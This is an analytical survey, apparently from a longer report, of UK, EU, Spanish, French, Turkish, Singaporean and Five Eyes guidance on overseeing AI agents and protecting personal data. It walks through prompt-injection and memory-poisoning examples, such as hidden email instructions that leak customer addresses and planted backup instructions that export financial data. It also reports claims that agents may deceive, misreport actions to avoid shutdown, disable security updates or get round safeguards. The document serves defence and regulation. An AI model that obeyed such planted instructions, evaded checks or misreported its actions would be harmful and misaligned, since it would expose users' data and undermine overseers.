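Some attacks would be difficult for a human reviewer to catch. OpenClaw keeps a long-term memory, and an attacker can plant instructions there a piece at a time. In IMDA's example, one instruction is to gather all relevant data in one place when preparing financial reports, and another is to export any such collection to an external backup. Each looks harmless, but together they make the agent send the company's financial data to the attacker the next time somebody asks for a report. A reviewer might well approve the transfer because it looks like a routine backup. IMDA therefore also recommends sending all outgoing traffic through a checkpoint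 that controls which services the agent can contact, which could stop the transfer even if the reviewer approves it.

Restarting the agent does not remove instructions planted in its memory. IMDA advises rebuilding the whole environment from a clean copy after a compromise. The Cyber Security Agency's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* gives the same advice and extends it to stored memory and connected services where relevant.

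## The UK Information Commissioner's report and shorter papers by other privacy authorities

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) regulates data protection in the UK. It published a report on agentic AI on 8 January 2026, two weeks before Singapore launched its framework (the date comes from the law firm Egemenoglu's *Approaches of Turkish and international authorities to agentic AI*). The report is part of a foresight series and has no legal force. The ICO says it is neither guidance nor a statement of formal regulatory expectations. It considers how existing data-protection law would apply to agents over the next two to five years, whereas IMDA advises organisations on how to run them.

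### What the ICO counts as agentic AI

The ICO considers a language model or similar general-purpose model to be agentic AI when developers connect it to things such as databases, memory, an operating system or tools that act on the outside world. The ICO expects agents to have four capabilities to some degree. They can take in many kinds of input, including unstructured text. They can plan, for example by dividing a task into smaller ones and checking for errors. They can act by using tools, running code, or interacting with people and other agents. They can also learn, which includes remembering a user's preferences.

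An AI agent's memory matters a good deal to a privacy regulator because it can hold personal data after a task is finished. In the earlier example, the travel agent keeps a record of which hotel the office worker turned down, even after the trip is over.

The ICO's report excludes chatbots that have no outside tools and narrow agents that cannot learn new approaches. It might therefore exclude Bank of Singapore's memo-drafting agents, which follow a set workflow, although IMDA includes them among its case studies.

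### The risks it calls new

The ICO lists eight data-protection risks as new, though several are old problems that agents make worse. The details are in the report's main chapter, *Data protection and privacy risks*.

An organisation must have a clear purpose for using personal data and must use no more than that purpose requires. Two of the risks are that an organisation using an open-ended agent may define the purpose broadly enough to cover anything, and that the agent may then collect more than it needs. The ICO says organisations should not give an agent access to information just because it might be useful later. The people it consulted disagreed about how to apply this. Some wanted users to choose in advance what an agent can see, and perhaps widen access once it has proved reliable. Others preferred broad access from the start, because context improves the results.

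An agent may also infer sensitive information that nobody gave it. UK law gives extra protection to "special category" data, such as data about health, ethnicity and religion. If a traveller asks for a step-free room and halal meals, a booking agent could infer a disability and a faith, and then use both in later choices. The ICO says organisations should check in advance whether their agent could make such inferences. If it could, they need a legal basis for the inferences, or they could place technical restrictions on the agent.

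Another risk is that people lose track of their data as it passes between agents. The ICO gives the example of a lettings company whose AI agent assesses how reliable an applicant is. An existing system might use only sources the company has approved, but a future agent could draw on a vast number of data sets and make inferences from them. If a source is wrong, the applicant may struggle to find the error, and correcting it at the source may not correct the inferences. An agent can also invent a fact and pass it to other agents or store it in a database, where it may affect many later decisions.

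The supply chain makes it harder to tell who is the controller and who is a processor handling data on the controller's behalf. Agents also give attackers new targets, such as an agent's goals or memory. Personal assistants could gather a person's messages, calendar, accounts and habits in one place, a risk the ICO attributes more to business models than to the technology. The remaining risk is a growing number of automated decisions about people.

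The ICO concludes that an agent's design affects how the law applies to it. The ICO is most worried about agents with no clear purpose, agents connected to databases they don't need, and agents that nobody can monitor or stop.

### Who is responsible, and who watches the agents

The ICO says an organisation cannot blame its agent for a mistake, because agents are not legal entities. An organisation that cannot fully control an agent's behaviour still decides whether to deploy it and how much risk to accept.

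It describes two kinds of oversight that many current agents allow. The deployer can limit what an agent may do or see, for example by requiring it to ask permission before it spends more than a set amount or opens certain personal data. A person can also watch the agent work, in a browser or through a running description of its actions.

The ICO is less confident about larger deployments. It says it is unclear whether organisations will be able to monitor a growing number of agents, and suggests they may need supervisor agents or a separate system that reads the logs and intervenes. IMDA also suggests using one agent to monitor another. Both arrangements still need human oversight, because someone has to check that the supervisor agent or separate system detects what it should.

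Agents can also make it harder for data protection officers to monitor compliance within their organisation. Employees who experiment with agents may start using personal data in ways nobody planned, and some agents exist only for a single task. The ICO thinks these officers could eventually direct "data protection agents" that look for risky uses of data across the organisation.

The ICO's expectations of suppliers go furthest beyond existing duties. It says suppliers should have good governance in place before they sell an agent and make sure the agent suits the customer, because members of the public are unlikely to have the skills to govern one. Data-protection law mostly imposes duties on controllers and processors. A company that sells an agent but never handles the buyer's data may be neither, so the ICO would struggle to enforce these expectations against it.

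### When a chain of steps becomes a decision

After leaving the EU, the UK kept its own version of the GDPR, including Article 22's restrictions on solely automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced those restrictions with looser ones, which took effect on 5 February 2026, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making* (2026). The ICO describes the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. Organisations may now make significant decisions without human involvement in more circumstances, though Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment* notes an exception for special category data. They must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, contest the outcome and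 obtain human intervention.

A company that uses an agent could fall under the exception without noticing. It might set up the agent for a task that involves no sensitive data and rely on the looser rule. If the agent then infers that an applicant has a health condition and uses this in its decision, the stricter rule may apply.

According to the law firm Knights' *What new ICO and CMA guidance means*, an agent falls under the rules on automated decisions if it makes a decision about a person, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and no human is meaningfully involved. In its January report, the ICO tells organisations to consider how an agent's decisions affect people, how to tell them about the automation, how they can contest a decision, and how a human can meaningfully intervene. The report gives no test for when a series of small steps adds up to a significant decision.

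The ICO's non-binding draft guidance on automated decisions, issued for consultation on 31 March 2026, is more helpful. According to the law firm Wiggin's *Automated decision making*, the ICO proposes to define a decision broadly, as a conclusion reached after consideration or analysis that may influence actions or engage someone's rights. It would define a similarly significant effect as one with an equivalent impact on a person's "circumstances, behaviour, opportunities, or choices".

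Suppose the lettings agent collects records about 60 applicants, gives each a reliability score, rejects the lowest 50 and books viewings for the rest. Rejecting an applicant is a decision, and probably a significant one, because the applicant loses the chance of a home. The score may also count as a decision, since it influences what the agent does next. The EU Court of Justice took a similar view of credit scores in the SCHUFA case, although UK courts do not have to follow that ruling.

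A member of staff who approves the ten viewings has no meaningful involvement in the 50 rejections, because those applicants have already been screened out. To be meaningfully involved, they would need to see the rejected applicants and the evidence behind the scores, and be able to change the outcome before any applicant hears about it. A right to human intervention afterwards is a separate safeguard that lets a rejected applicant challenge the decision, but it does not make the original decision any less automated.

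Both definitions are broad, and neither specifies whether an organisation should judge each step separately or consider the combined effect. An agent's choice of which database to search may look trivial, yet it could determine the score. A law firm's summary, Mondaq's *ICO tech futures report*, advises organisations to map where significant automated decisions may occur. Such mapping is easier for a fixed procedure than for an agent that makes a new plan each time.

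Some organisations already seem to miss automated decisions made by systems simpler than AI agents. The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*. The ICO found that many of those using automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it. Thirty employers are too few to show how common the problem is across the economy. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), which accompanies the draft guidance, also refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Employers that don't recognise when a CV filter makes a decision seem unlikely to recognise when an agent makes one partway through a task.

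### Four scenarios

The ICO's *Scenarios for the future of agentic AI* combines two uncertainties, how capable agents will become and how widely people will use them. The scenarios are a planning exercise, and the ICO warns readers not to assume that the uses it imagines are lawful or desirable.

| Scenario | Use | Capability | Main sources of harm | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce, simple agents | Low | Low | Agents given tasks they cannot do reliably, sometimes without the employer's permission | Heavy, with people checking outputs and approving access to tools |
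| Just good enough to be everywhere | High | Low | Frequent errors and careless deployment | Frequent checkpoints and approval task by task, at high cost |
| Agents in waiting | Low | High | Misuse of agents that work well | Better tools for controlling agents, but few shared standards and oversight mechanisms |
| Ubiquitous agents | High | High | Agents that invade privacy while working as intended, and careless or malicious users | Mistakes are hard to spot among so much activity |

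In the second scenario, the ICO expects some irresponsible or ill-informed users to skip the checks because they cost so much. In the fourth, errors are rarer but harder to find. Better agents therefore do not make oversight easy in the ICO's scenarios, and automation bias is another reason to doubt that they would.

The ICO treats capability as a single variable that includes autonomy, reliability and alignment (how far an agent does what people intend), though it acknowledges that these may not improve together. It also assumes that developers have made some progress in controlling agents in the two high-capability scenarios. As a result, none of the four scenarios describes agents that are very capable but hard to control. That omission now looks important because, by October 2026, the ICO was contacting developers about reports of agents getting round safeguards.

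### Uses that could protect privacy

The ICO also wants agents that help with data protection. Its *Innovation opportunities* proposes an agent that reads privacy policies and cookie notices and compares them with its user's preferences. Two in five UK adults told an ICO survey that they never read cookie policies or settings, so even a basic agent might do better than many people do for themselves. *Innovation opportunities* also proposes an agent that stays on the user's device, compares several contract offers and picks one without giving the companies any personal information.

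The ICO suggests agents that help organisations answer freedom-of-information requests and people's requests for copies of their data. Developers would have to deal with agents inventing facts, and organisations would need to check that the personal information they sent people was accurate. The ICO would also welcome tests of whether an agent complies with data-protection law, both in how the organisation has set it up and in the actions it recommends or takes.

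A privacy assistant, meaning an agent that protects someone's personal information, may need to know a lot about that person, and the ICO lists the concentration of data in personal assistants as a risk. Keeping the agent on the user's device would reduce this problem, but a privacy assistant run by a large online company might make it worse.

### What the ICO has done since

The ICO addressed agents again on 8 October 2026, after ten large AI developers had changed, or promised to change, how they handle personal data. Heaton (2026, *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*) reports that the ICO contacted several developers about agents getting round safeguards. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

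The ICO also asked organisations to submit evidence by 20 November on how they use and control agents. The request covers six themes, including security, logging and who counts as the controller, according to Rijo (2026) in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*. The answers will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which would carry more legal weight than the January report.

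On 13 November, the ICO published another report, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), on language models and agents in online advertising. Organisations use or are exploring them for tasks such as setting campaign goals. The ICO applies existing law to these systems and still lists its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. It has also joined other UK regulators in a statement on agents.

### The European Data Protection Supervisor

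The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how the EU's own institutions use personal data. Its *TechSonar Report 2025-2026*, from November 2025, is an annual forecast of technology trends with no legal force. The report's entry on agentic AI covers many of the same risks as the ICO's report but recommends no measures.

The nearest thing to an oversight recommendation is in the foreword by the supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski. He expects people to become "shepherds of AI agents" who do fewer tasks themselves and concentrate on overseeing the systems that do. He wants people to keep making independent choices and remain accountable for their decisions. A shepherd watches a whole flock without approving each step, so the role resembles Singapore's older category of a human over the loop. The shepherd image does not explain how a person would spot a bad decision about one individual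 among thousands.

Beyond data-protection duties, the EDPS warns that agents could manipulate people or reduce them to data points. It is also concerned about agents built into a device's operating system that have wide access to the owner's data and give the owner no real choice.

Part of the entry is out of date. In November 2025, the EDPS wrote that nobody had yet built agents that could manage complex business processes independently. Six months later, IMDA's case studies included Dayos, whose agent was handling most IT tickets without an engineer. IT support is a fairly narrow process, but the example suggests that organisations need practical oversight measures sooner than the EDPS expected.

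### The Turkish authority

Turkey's Personal Data Protection Authority announced its guidance on agentic AI on 12 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *Personal Data Protection Authority has published the Agentic AI Guideline*. The document, titled *Etken Yapay Zekâ*, is dated February (Werner, 2026, *Turkey's Data Protection Authority Warns of Privacy Risks in Emerging Agentic AI*). It explains how the authority views agents under Turkey's data-protection law but does not create new law.

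The authority defines agentic systems as those that can carry out a series of actions without continuous human guidance. Under this definition, oversight has to come from something other than a person directing every step. According to Mondaq, the text also covers the general risks of agents, the risks under the data-protection law, and points to consider when protecting personal data.

### The French CNIL

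The CNIL and the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique (CIANum), a council that advises on AI and digital policy, jointly wrote *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* and published it on 20 July 2026. The note is not binding, and the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright describes it as exploratory in *La CNIL et le Conseil de l'IA et du numérique publient une*. The note nevertheless contains more specific oversight measures than either the ICO's report or the EDPS's entry.

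The note gives the example of an employee at a large technology company whose agent deleted many of her work emails while she struggled to stop it remotely. An approval checkpoint could have prevented the deletion, and a working stop button could have limited it. CNIL and CIANum recommend both. They suggest that organisations rank the actions an agent can take on each connected service by risk, based on whether the action reads, changes or deletes data, whether it sends data elsewhere, and whether the data are sensitive, such as health or financial records. The riskiest actions would need human approval, and users could choose which other actions also need it. A "kill switch" would let users interrupt the agent at any time.

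These proposals go further than Article 22 of the GDPR, which would not normally cover the deletion of a user's emails. CNIL and CIANum say in the summary of their note that the law will need to require human validation for the most critical decisions, but in the body they say only that organisations could require approval.

The note restates the rule under Article 22 that a purely formal sign-off does not count as human involvement. It attributes this rule to the SCHUFA ruling, though the rule appears more directly in the data-protection authorities' 2018 guidelines. The note also calls for sector-specific recommendations on when an agent's work falls under Article 22 and how human supervision should work in practice.

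CNIL and CIANum also propose limiting what an agent remembers. Each agent would have its own memory, closed to other agents by default, and its contents could expire after a set time. This could stop one agent from using information that a person gave another agent for a different purpose. The note also suggests comparing agents' memories to keep them accurate and consistent, but this is hard to combine with isolation because the comparison would require access to all of them.

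CNIL and CIANum want users to be able to see, for each task, which personal data the system used, which agents and outside services took part, what they exchanged and in what order. A full record would help establish who was responsible when something went wrong, though few users are likely to read it otherwise. CNIL and CIANum also want evaluations of how well agents protect personal data, with published results, and say this would take dedicated staff and money.

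## The Spanish data-protection agency's guidance

Spain's data-protection authority, the Agencia Española de Protección de Datos (AEPD), published its guidance on 18 February 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *AEPD publishes guidance on Agentic Artificial Intelligence from a data protection perspective* (2026). The guidance came out five months before the French note and covers much of the same material in more technical detail. The English version, AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), is 71 pages long. It is written for controllers and processors, and the AEPD describes it as an introductory study that does not try to be exhaustive. It creates no new duties, but the GDPR duties it explains are binding, and the AEPD enforces them in Spain.

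The AEPD advises organisations to begin by setting the technology aside. Its example is an agent that notices a trip in an employee's calendar and books it. An office assistant or an outside travel agency would use the same calendar and booking services, so the same questions arise about purpose, legal basis and how much data to use. Once the organisation has answered them, it can look at what the agent changes. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *AEPD guidance on agentic AI and data protection* (2026) concludes that adding an agent will often alter the processing enough to warrant reassessing compliance.

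### Four sources of vulnerability

The AEPD traces the weaknesses of agents to their contact with the environment, the services they connect to, their memory and their autonomy.

An agent interacts with its environment by reading mailboxes, minutes and databases inside the organisation and exchanging information with websites and services outside it. The AEPD calls each request to an outside tool a "de facto partial output". When an employee asks for a trip, the agent sends her destination and dates to several hotel sites as it searches. She sees the finished itinerary but probably not these searches, and the controller may not see them either.

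Each service an agent connects to has its own contracts, software and storage, and each supplier can change these without consulting the others. Personal data may end up in several places under different terms. If one supplier goes offline or returns inconsistent data, this can also cause a series of failures in the agent's work.

The AEPD covers memory in the most detail. An agent's short-term memory covers the current task, while its long-term memory may hold facts about users, examples of past work, and working rules the agent has refined for itself. The AEPD is concerned that this memory may contain irrelevant, outdated or contradictory information, keep it for too long, or include instructions planted by an attacker. Activity logs are a separate kind of memory with their own risks. If a company uses one language model for customer complaints, payroll questions and sick leave, the model's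 log can collect information about the same person from all three. The company can't simply turn the logs off, because it needs them to find out what went wrong after an incident.

An autonomous agent chooses its own steps, and mistakes can build up from one step to the next. In the AEPD's example, an agent makes a badly worded database query about someone, receives incomplete data, treats them as complete, draws a false conclusion and acts on it. The guidance gives no error rates, but if an agent gets each step right 98 per cent of the time, and errors are independent, it will complete a 20-step task without a mistake only about 67 per cent of the time. An agent may also take different steps when someone repeats the same request, which makes errors hard to reproduce and earlier tests less informative.

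### Agents that seem to work, and the staff who build them

People may trust an agent because it appears to work, without much evidence that it does. The AEPD calls this an "illusion of reliability". It arises when an agent's reasoning is spread over many steps and tools, and the people in charge lack the training to follow it. Automation bias then makes them less likely to question the results. An agent can give a fluent, consistent answer even when it has looked in the wrong database.

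The illusion is strongest when the people who trust the agent also built it. The AEPD adds "BYOAgentic", short for "Build Your Own Agentic", to the familiar problem of staff bringing their own phones or chatbots to work. The term describes employees creating agents outside the organisation's policies. The AEPD's example is n8n, a tool for connecting services into an automated workflow. Such tools are useful for prototypes, and even an untrained user can easily produce something that seems to work.

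The AEPD says that when a company redesigns a process around an AI agent, at least the managers responsible for the business function, IT and quality should take part, along with the data-protection officer where appropriate. Without them, a sales assistant could redesign a process in an afternoon by connecting her work mailbox, a customer spreadsheet and a language model. If the agent answered the first 20 emails well, she might leave it running even though nobody had checked where the data go, how long each service keeps them, or what happens if a customer asks the company to erase them.

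The guidance's remedies are governance, training and qualified developers. These work best for agents the organisation knows about. To find the others, an organisation would need to look for unfamiliar connections to its mail and databases. Giving staff an approved way to build what they need would also help.

### Threats with and without an attacker

The AEPD divides threats into those from authorised processing and those from unauthorised processing. Authorised processing can harm people even when the organisation has a legal basis and no attack has occurred. An agent may collect too much data, infer a health condition, or use a customer's old complaint in an unrelated case. It may also store its own conclusions in long-term memory and later treat them as evidence. In a system with several agents, this could repeat a biased decision thousands of times before anyone notices.

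One threat in this group is that an organisation may blame the person supervising the agent for a failure caused by poor design or governance. The AEPD says supervisors should have clear but limited responsibility, and that their presence does not replace the controller's duty of care.

Unauthorised processing includes most deliberate attacks, and prompt injection is the main one. An attacker might hide instructions in an email as white text on a white background, and the agent could follow them when it summarises the message, even if no user clicks on anything. In slower attacks, the attacker plants false information early in a long task, and by the time it has an effect, the agent has mixed it with legitimate data and can no longer identify its source. Some instructions stay inactive until a particular event, such as an export.

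Better security helps mainly against attackers, but an agent that has never been hacked can still routinely break data-protection law by reading more data than it needs.

### The Rule of 2

The AEPD recommends a simple test, the Rule of 2, as a minimum for every agent. The rule began in browser security. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, tells its programmers in *The Rule Of 2* to combine no more than two of three things: untrustworthy input, a programming language prone to memory errors, and high privilege. The AEPD dates the rule to 2021, but the software developer Simon Willison, in *Chromium Docs*, says it first appeared in 2019. Chromium's page includes bug figures from March 2019, which is consistent with the earlier date.

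Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) adapted it to agents, and the AEPD cites Meta's version. It counts three properties:

- **Untrusted input.** The agent processes material from people the organisation has no reason to trust, such as incoming email or web pages.
- **Sensitive access.** The agent can reach private data or important systems.
- **Power to act.** The agent can change something or send information out.

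A typical attack needs all three properties, because malicious text must reach the agent, and the agent must then access something valuable and send or alter it. Meta says an agent that needs all three in one session should not operate autonomously and should have at least human approval or another reliable check. The AEPD says organisations should not allow an agent to have all three without restriction.

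A furniture shop might use an agent that reads incoming email, looks up customer records and sends replies. Anyone can write to the shop, so the input is untrusted. The records contain names, addresses and orders, and the agent can send messages by itself. The agent therefore has all three properties. An attacker could email to ask when a sofa will arrive and add a hidden instruction to include the addresses of the last 50 customers in the reply. If the agent follows the instruction, the attacker gets the list before anyone at the shop has opened the email.

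Now suppose the shop no longer lets the agent act on its own. The agent writes a draft, and an employee reads it and decides whether to send it. The hidden instruction may still put the 50 addresses in the draft, but they would look very odd in a reply about a sofa.

After removing the "send" button, the shop has to check that the agent has no other way to act. The AEPD also counts changes to the agent's long-term memory and copies of sensitive information sent to other internal systems as actions. If the agent saves notes for future cases, an attacker could use them to influence later replies. The agent must also be unable to load images from arbitrary web addresses, because it could hide stolen data in the address it requests. Once the shop has closed these routes, the agent has two properties and passes the test. Its safety then depends heavily on the employee, and Meta concedes that a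 user may confirm a warning without reading it.

The shop could instead remove the agent's access to sensitive data. The agent could then answer questions about opening hours and returns without approval, but it couldn't tell a customer where her sofa is. Even this version is hard to reconcile with the AEPD's wording that such an agent must have no access to personal data, because a customer's email normally contains her name and address. A sensible compromise might be to let the agent see only the message it is answering and keep none of it afterwards.

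The shop could remove untrusted input by replacing email with a form that accepts only an order number and a question from a fixed list. Without free text, an attacker would have very little room to hide an instruction, so the agent could look up orders and reply without approval. Customers with unusual problems would need another way to reach the shop.

### What the rule misses

The form-based agent passes the test but can still cause a data breach, for example by confusing two customers called García and sending one the other's address. Meta lists agents' mistakes, invented facts and excessive permissions among the problems the rule does not solve. The AEPD adds that the rule does not ensure that data are complete, current and unbiased, that the agent uses only the data it needs, or that the organisation respects the extra limits on decisions involving children or sensitive data.

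Some agents with only two of the properties are also dangerous. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, liked the rule but objected to Meta's diagram labelling the combination of untrusted input and power to act as "safe". Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that sensitive access was meant to include any system that matters, and Meta changed the label to "lower risk". The AEPD's explanation of this combination mentions only sensitive information and personal data. A reader who relied on it might approve an agent that has no access to customer records but can cancel every delivery on instructions in a stranger's email.

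The rule's strength is that it does not depend on detecting malicious text. The AEPD also recommends filters to detect such text, but Willison describes a study in which researchers got past 12 published defences, most of them with success rates above 90 per cent. Filters may stop careless attackers, but they are a poor reason to let an agent keep all three properties.

### Autonomy and human intervention

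The AEPD lists the same four levels of autonomy as the framework from Singapore's IMDA, from an agent that only proposes actions to one that a human merely observes. Its suggested approval checkpoints are also nearly identical, including the example of a delivery route twice as long as the median. The AEPD cites the IMDA framework, so the similarity is not evidence that the two regulators reached the same view independently.

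The guidance says the controller must choose a level separately for each use of personal data, based on the context, purpose and risk to people, and must justify and document the choice with evidence. The furniture shop might let its agent sort emails by subject without approval but require a person to confirm refunds. The AEPD also suggests that people set the main steps of a task and leave only the details to the agent. A law firm could set the stages of a court procedure and let agents work out how to complete each one. Organisations can also have an agent observe how people work before it adapts its responses.

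The agency says an agent that finds a user's password or other credentials in its memory may need to ask before using them for a critical step. Singapore's list does not include this checkpoint.

The AEPD draws its criteria for human reviewers from its earlier blog post, *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. Reviewers need the authority to change the outcome and the training to judge it. They must be independent, which would be doubtful if a manager held every rejection against them. They must be diligent, and the organisation should consider whether automation bias affects them. They also need suitable tools, information and enough time for each decision.

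The information requirement is demanding because it includes relevant facts that the agent did not take into account. A log of what the agent looked at doesn't show what else it should have looked at. A reviewer at the shop would therefore need her own access to the customer's records and could not rely on the agent's summary. Elsewhere, the AEPD suggests hiding some details from reviewers so that a person's name or background does not bias them. The organisation first has to work out which details are irrelevant to the decision.

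The AEPD suggests that two people check the result when an automated process has a major effect on people's rights. It also calls for regular audits of whether human supervision is effective, but does not explain how to conduct them. IMDA proposed its two measurements, override rates and response times, three months later.

### Undoing and stopping an agent's actions

The AEPD asks controllers to consider from the design stage how to reverse certain actions, especially where an agent can change personal data. For example, a shop that keeps earlier versions of its records can restore an address that the agent has overwritten. But it cannot take back an email that has revealed the address to a stranger, so someone has to approve the email before the agent sends it.

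Automatic "circuit breakers" can interrupt an agent that enters an endless loop, drifts from its goal or starts reading data in bulk. A fixed limit can also cap the number of steps it takes. These measures work faster than a human supervisor could, but an agent that discloses one wrong address will not trigger an alarm designed for mass access.

### Limits on memory and outside services

The main way to control an agent's memory is to divide it by purpose, case and user, so that the shop's agent can't use one customer's complaint when it replies to another customer. How strict the division should be depends on the use. The AEPD also advises keeping the organisation's memory separate from each user's, because an employee's preferences may reasonably affect the style of a letter but should not affect who gets a refund.

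The AEPD says organisations should set expiry dates for different kinds of data and be able to turn off an agent's long-term storage for risky tasks. Turning it off must be a technical setting, not just an instruction to the agent to disregard what it has stored. Regular cleaning can remove old entries, contradictions, harmful content and passwords left in the memory. The memory must also be searchable, or the organisation will struggle to answer people who ask to see, correct or erase their data.

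Some of these limits seem to conflict with the AEPD's call for records detailed enough to repeat a decision. Organisations would have to keep the inputs, the data exchanged at each step and the settings that control randomness. The AEPD proposes keeping this content in a separate log for each purpose. A shared component, such as the language model, would record only where requests came from and what type they were. This prevents the model's log from becoming a central record of everyone's data, but the separate logs still contain personal data and need their own access controls and expiry dates.

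The AEPD recommends a catalogue of the outside services that agents may use, including each service's version and reliability. The catalogue can serve as a whitelist, which blocks calls to any service not on it, including services the agent has invented. Each task should have a narrower list. Organisations should check both what an agent sends to a tool and what comes back, since a permitted service can still receive too much data or return a malicious instruction.

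Using a service may also have legal consequences. Just to read the news, an agent could accept a website's terms or consent to tracking on an employee's behalf. The AEPD suggests giving the agent one-time identifiers instead of the employee's identity, which would make such consent less effective and profiling harder.

### Repeated tests and the data-protection officer

"Golden testing" compares an agent's results with results that people have already judged correct. The furniture shop could keep 100 old emails with good replies and run the agent on them after each change to its model, tools or instructions. The AEPD thinks this can also reveal the effects of changes in suppliers' legal terms. The shop would have to run each test several times and decide which differences are acceptable, such as different wording in a polite reply, and which are errors, such as a wrong digit in a refund.

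The AEPD warns against "checkbox security", its term for accumulating safeguards without evidence that they serve their purpose. It also argues that organisations should automate the supervision of an automated process at least as much as the process itself. Automated supervision makes sense for checking thousands of database requests, but people then need to test the supervising software too.

The data-protection officer advises the organisation and monitors its compliance. The AEPD wants this officer to understand how agents work, know the technical alternatives, and help choose and configure the agents. It also expects officers to look for ways agents could protect data, such as by monitoring changes in suppliers' contracts. The ICO, by contrast, was worried that officers would struggle to keep up with agents already spreading through an organisation. Involving officers early is better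 where possible, but it does little about agents that employees, such as a sales assistant, can build for themselves in an afternoon.

### Article 22 and a chain of small steps

Using an agent does not automatically bring a process under Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The AEPD gives the example of an agent that finds events online, summarises them and sends them to employees according to their stated interests. This process is automated and uses personal data, but it involves no such decision.

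The AEPD uses the European authorities' earlier guidelines to judge whether an effect is significant. It looks at whether a decision could significantly affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a lasting effect, or, in extreme cases, lead to exclusion or discrimination. The AEPD gives no explicit rule for adding up small steps that seem harmless individually.

The AEPD nevertheless generally favours looking at the whole chain of steps. It assesses the processing and its effects on people, and treats the agent as a means of carrying out that processing. It also recommends automatic checks on "partial decisions" at points where errors could build up. Splitting a decision across ten tool calls should therefore not put it outside Article 22, although the guidance never says this directly.

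Suppose the furniture shop lets customers pay in instalments. Its agent reads a customer's payment history, labels her a late payer, finds an old debt in an outside database, removes the instalment option from her account and sends her a list of other ways to pay. Together these steps refuse her credit, though none is called a refusal. Whether the effect is significant would depend on the amount and her circumstances. If it is, the "late payer" label may count as the decision, as the credit score did in the SCHUFA case.

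A controller may not have planned such a decision. The AEPD says that losing control over an agent's reasoning can lead to automated decisions that breach Article 22. The shop might have asked the agent only to reply about payment options, and the agent might have added the credit check itself. An assessment before launch would miss this unless the shop had also limited the databases and account settings the agent could use.

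When Article 22 applies, the controller needs one of the permitted grounds and must tell people about the logic and likely consequences of the decision. Even when it does not apply, the AEPD expects controllers to manage the risks of automated actions, such as an agent sending personal data to the wrong person.

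## Security guidance from six national cyber agencies and from Singapore

Cyber agencies protect computer systems, so their advice also covers agents that never touch personal data. The fullest text is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the National Cyber Security Centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. The guidance creates no legal duties.

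The agencies wrote this guidance for governments, industry and operators of critical infrastructure, where they say agents are increasingly in use. They still advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. This is stricter than the framework from Singapore's IMDA, which lets each organisation judge how much risk it can tolerate.

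The agencies' main recommendation is to use agents for low-risk work, but much of their detailed advice concerns agents that can approve payments or delete critical records. This is partly because an agent given a routine task may also be able to take dangerous actions. An agent that installs software updates, for example, may also be able to delete files. The agencies ask developers to ensure that an agent approved for low-risk work cannot move on to riskier work by itself. But a company whose agent already approves payments has gone beyond the main recommendation, and the agencies don't say whether it should stop.

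### Five kinds of risk

The agencies divide the risks into five categories and give an invented scenario for each.

**Privilege risks** come from giving an agent too much access. In the agencies' scenario, a company lets an agent handle procurement and gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. The company reviews these permissions only at launch, and other agents come to trust the procurement agent's output. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments. Security specialists call this a "confused deputy", because someone with few rights has tricked a program with more rights into acting for them. The payments trigger no alert and look normal in the logs because the account is allowed to make them.

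**Design and configuration risks** come from how an organisation puts the system together. For example, a customer-support agent includes another company's scheduling component, and that component received broad access at start-up without a thorough review. When an attacker compromises the component, the agent still relies on old permission checks, so it can use account functions that should need a new check each time. The attacker then moves on to the billing and refund agents, because little separates them from the first agent.

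**Behaviour risks** arise when an agent does something its developers or operators did not want. For example, suppose an update agent has permission to write to files across a company's devices. A malicious employee asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. It does both, although the employee is not in the IT group that should have such powers. Even without an attacker, an agent that has to keep a system running as much as possible might turn off security updates to avoid restarts. The agencies add that some AI systems have shown they can deceive people, and that an agent might misreport its actions to avoid being shut down.

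**Structural risks** come from the connections between agents and tools. In the agencies' scenario, a small fault makes a group of agents replan repeatedly and pass unclear tasks to one another until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then invent results, which others accept as true. One agent picks a malicious tool, which sends back instructions that compromise another agent and expose sensitive documents. Agents choose tools partly by their written descriptions and tend to pick those described persuasively, so an attacker can word a description to get a malicious tool chosen. The agencies recommend writing these descriptions in a standard format without persuasive language.

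**Accountability risks** make it hard to establish what went wrong. If several agents share the work of approving a payment, each may see only part of the task and keep its own log. Tools may also take actions that the monitoring system can't detect. Recording everything only partly helps, because the logs become long and repetitive.

The categories overlap a good deal. The procurement scenario also involves permissions that nobody rechecked, misplaced trust between agents and misleading logs. An organisation would probably benefit more from checking a system against all five categories than from deciding which category an incident belongs to.

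### Least privilege for a program that plans its own steps

Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program, whose fixed steps let a developer list the files and services it needs. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so an administrator may grant it access to everything it could conceivably need. In the agencies' scenario, the company gave the procurement agent broad access to reduce friction.

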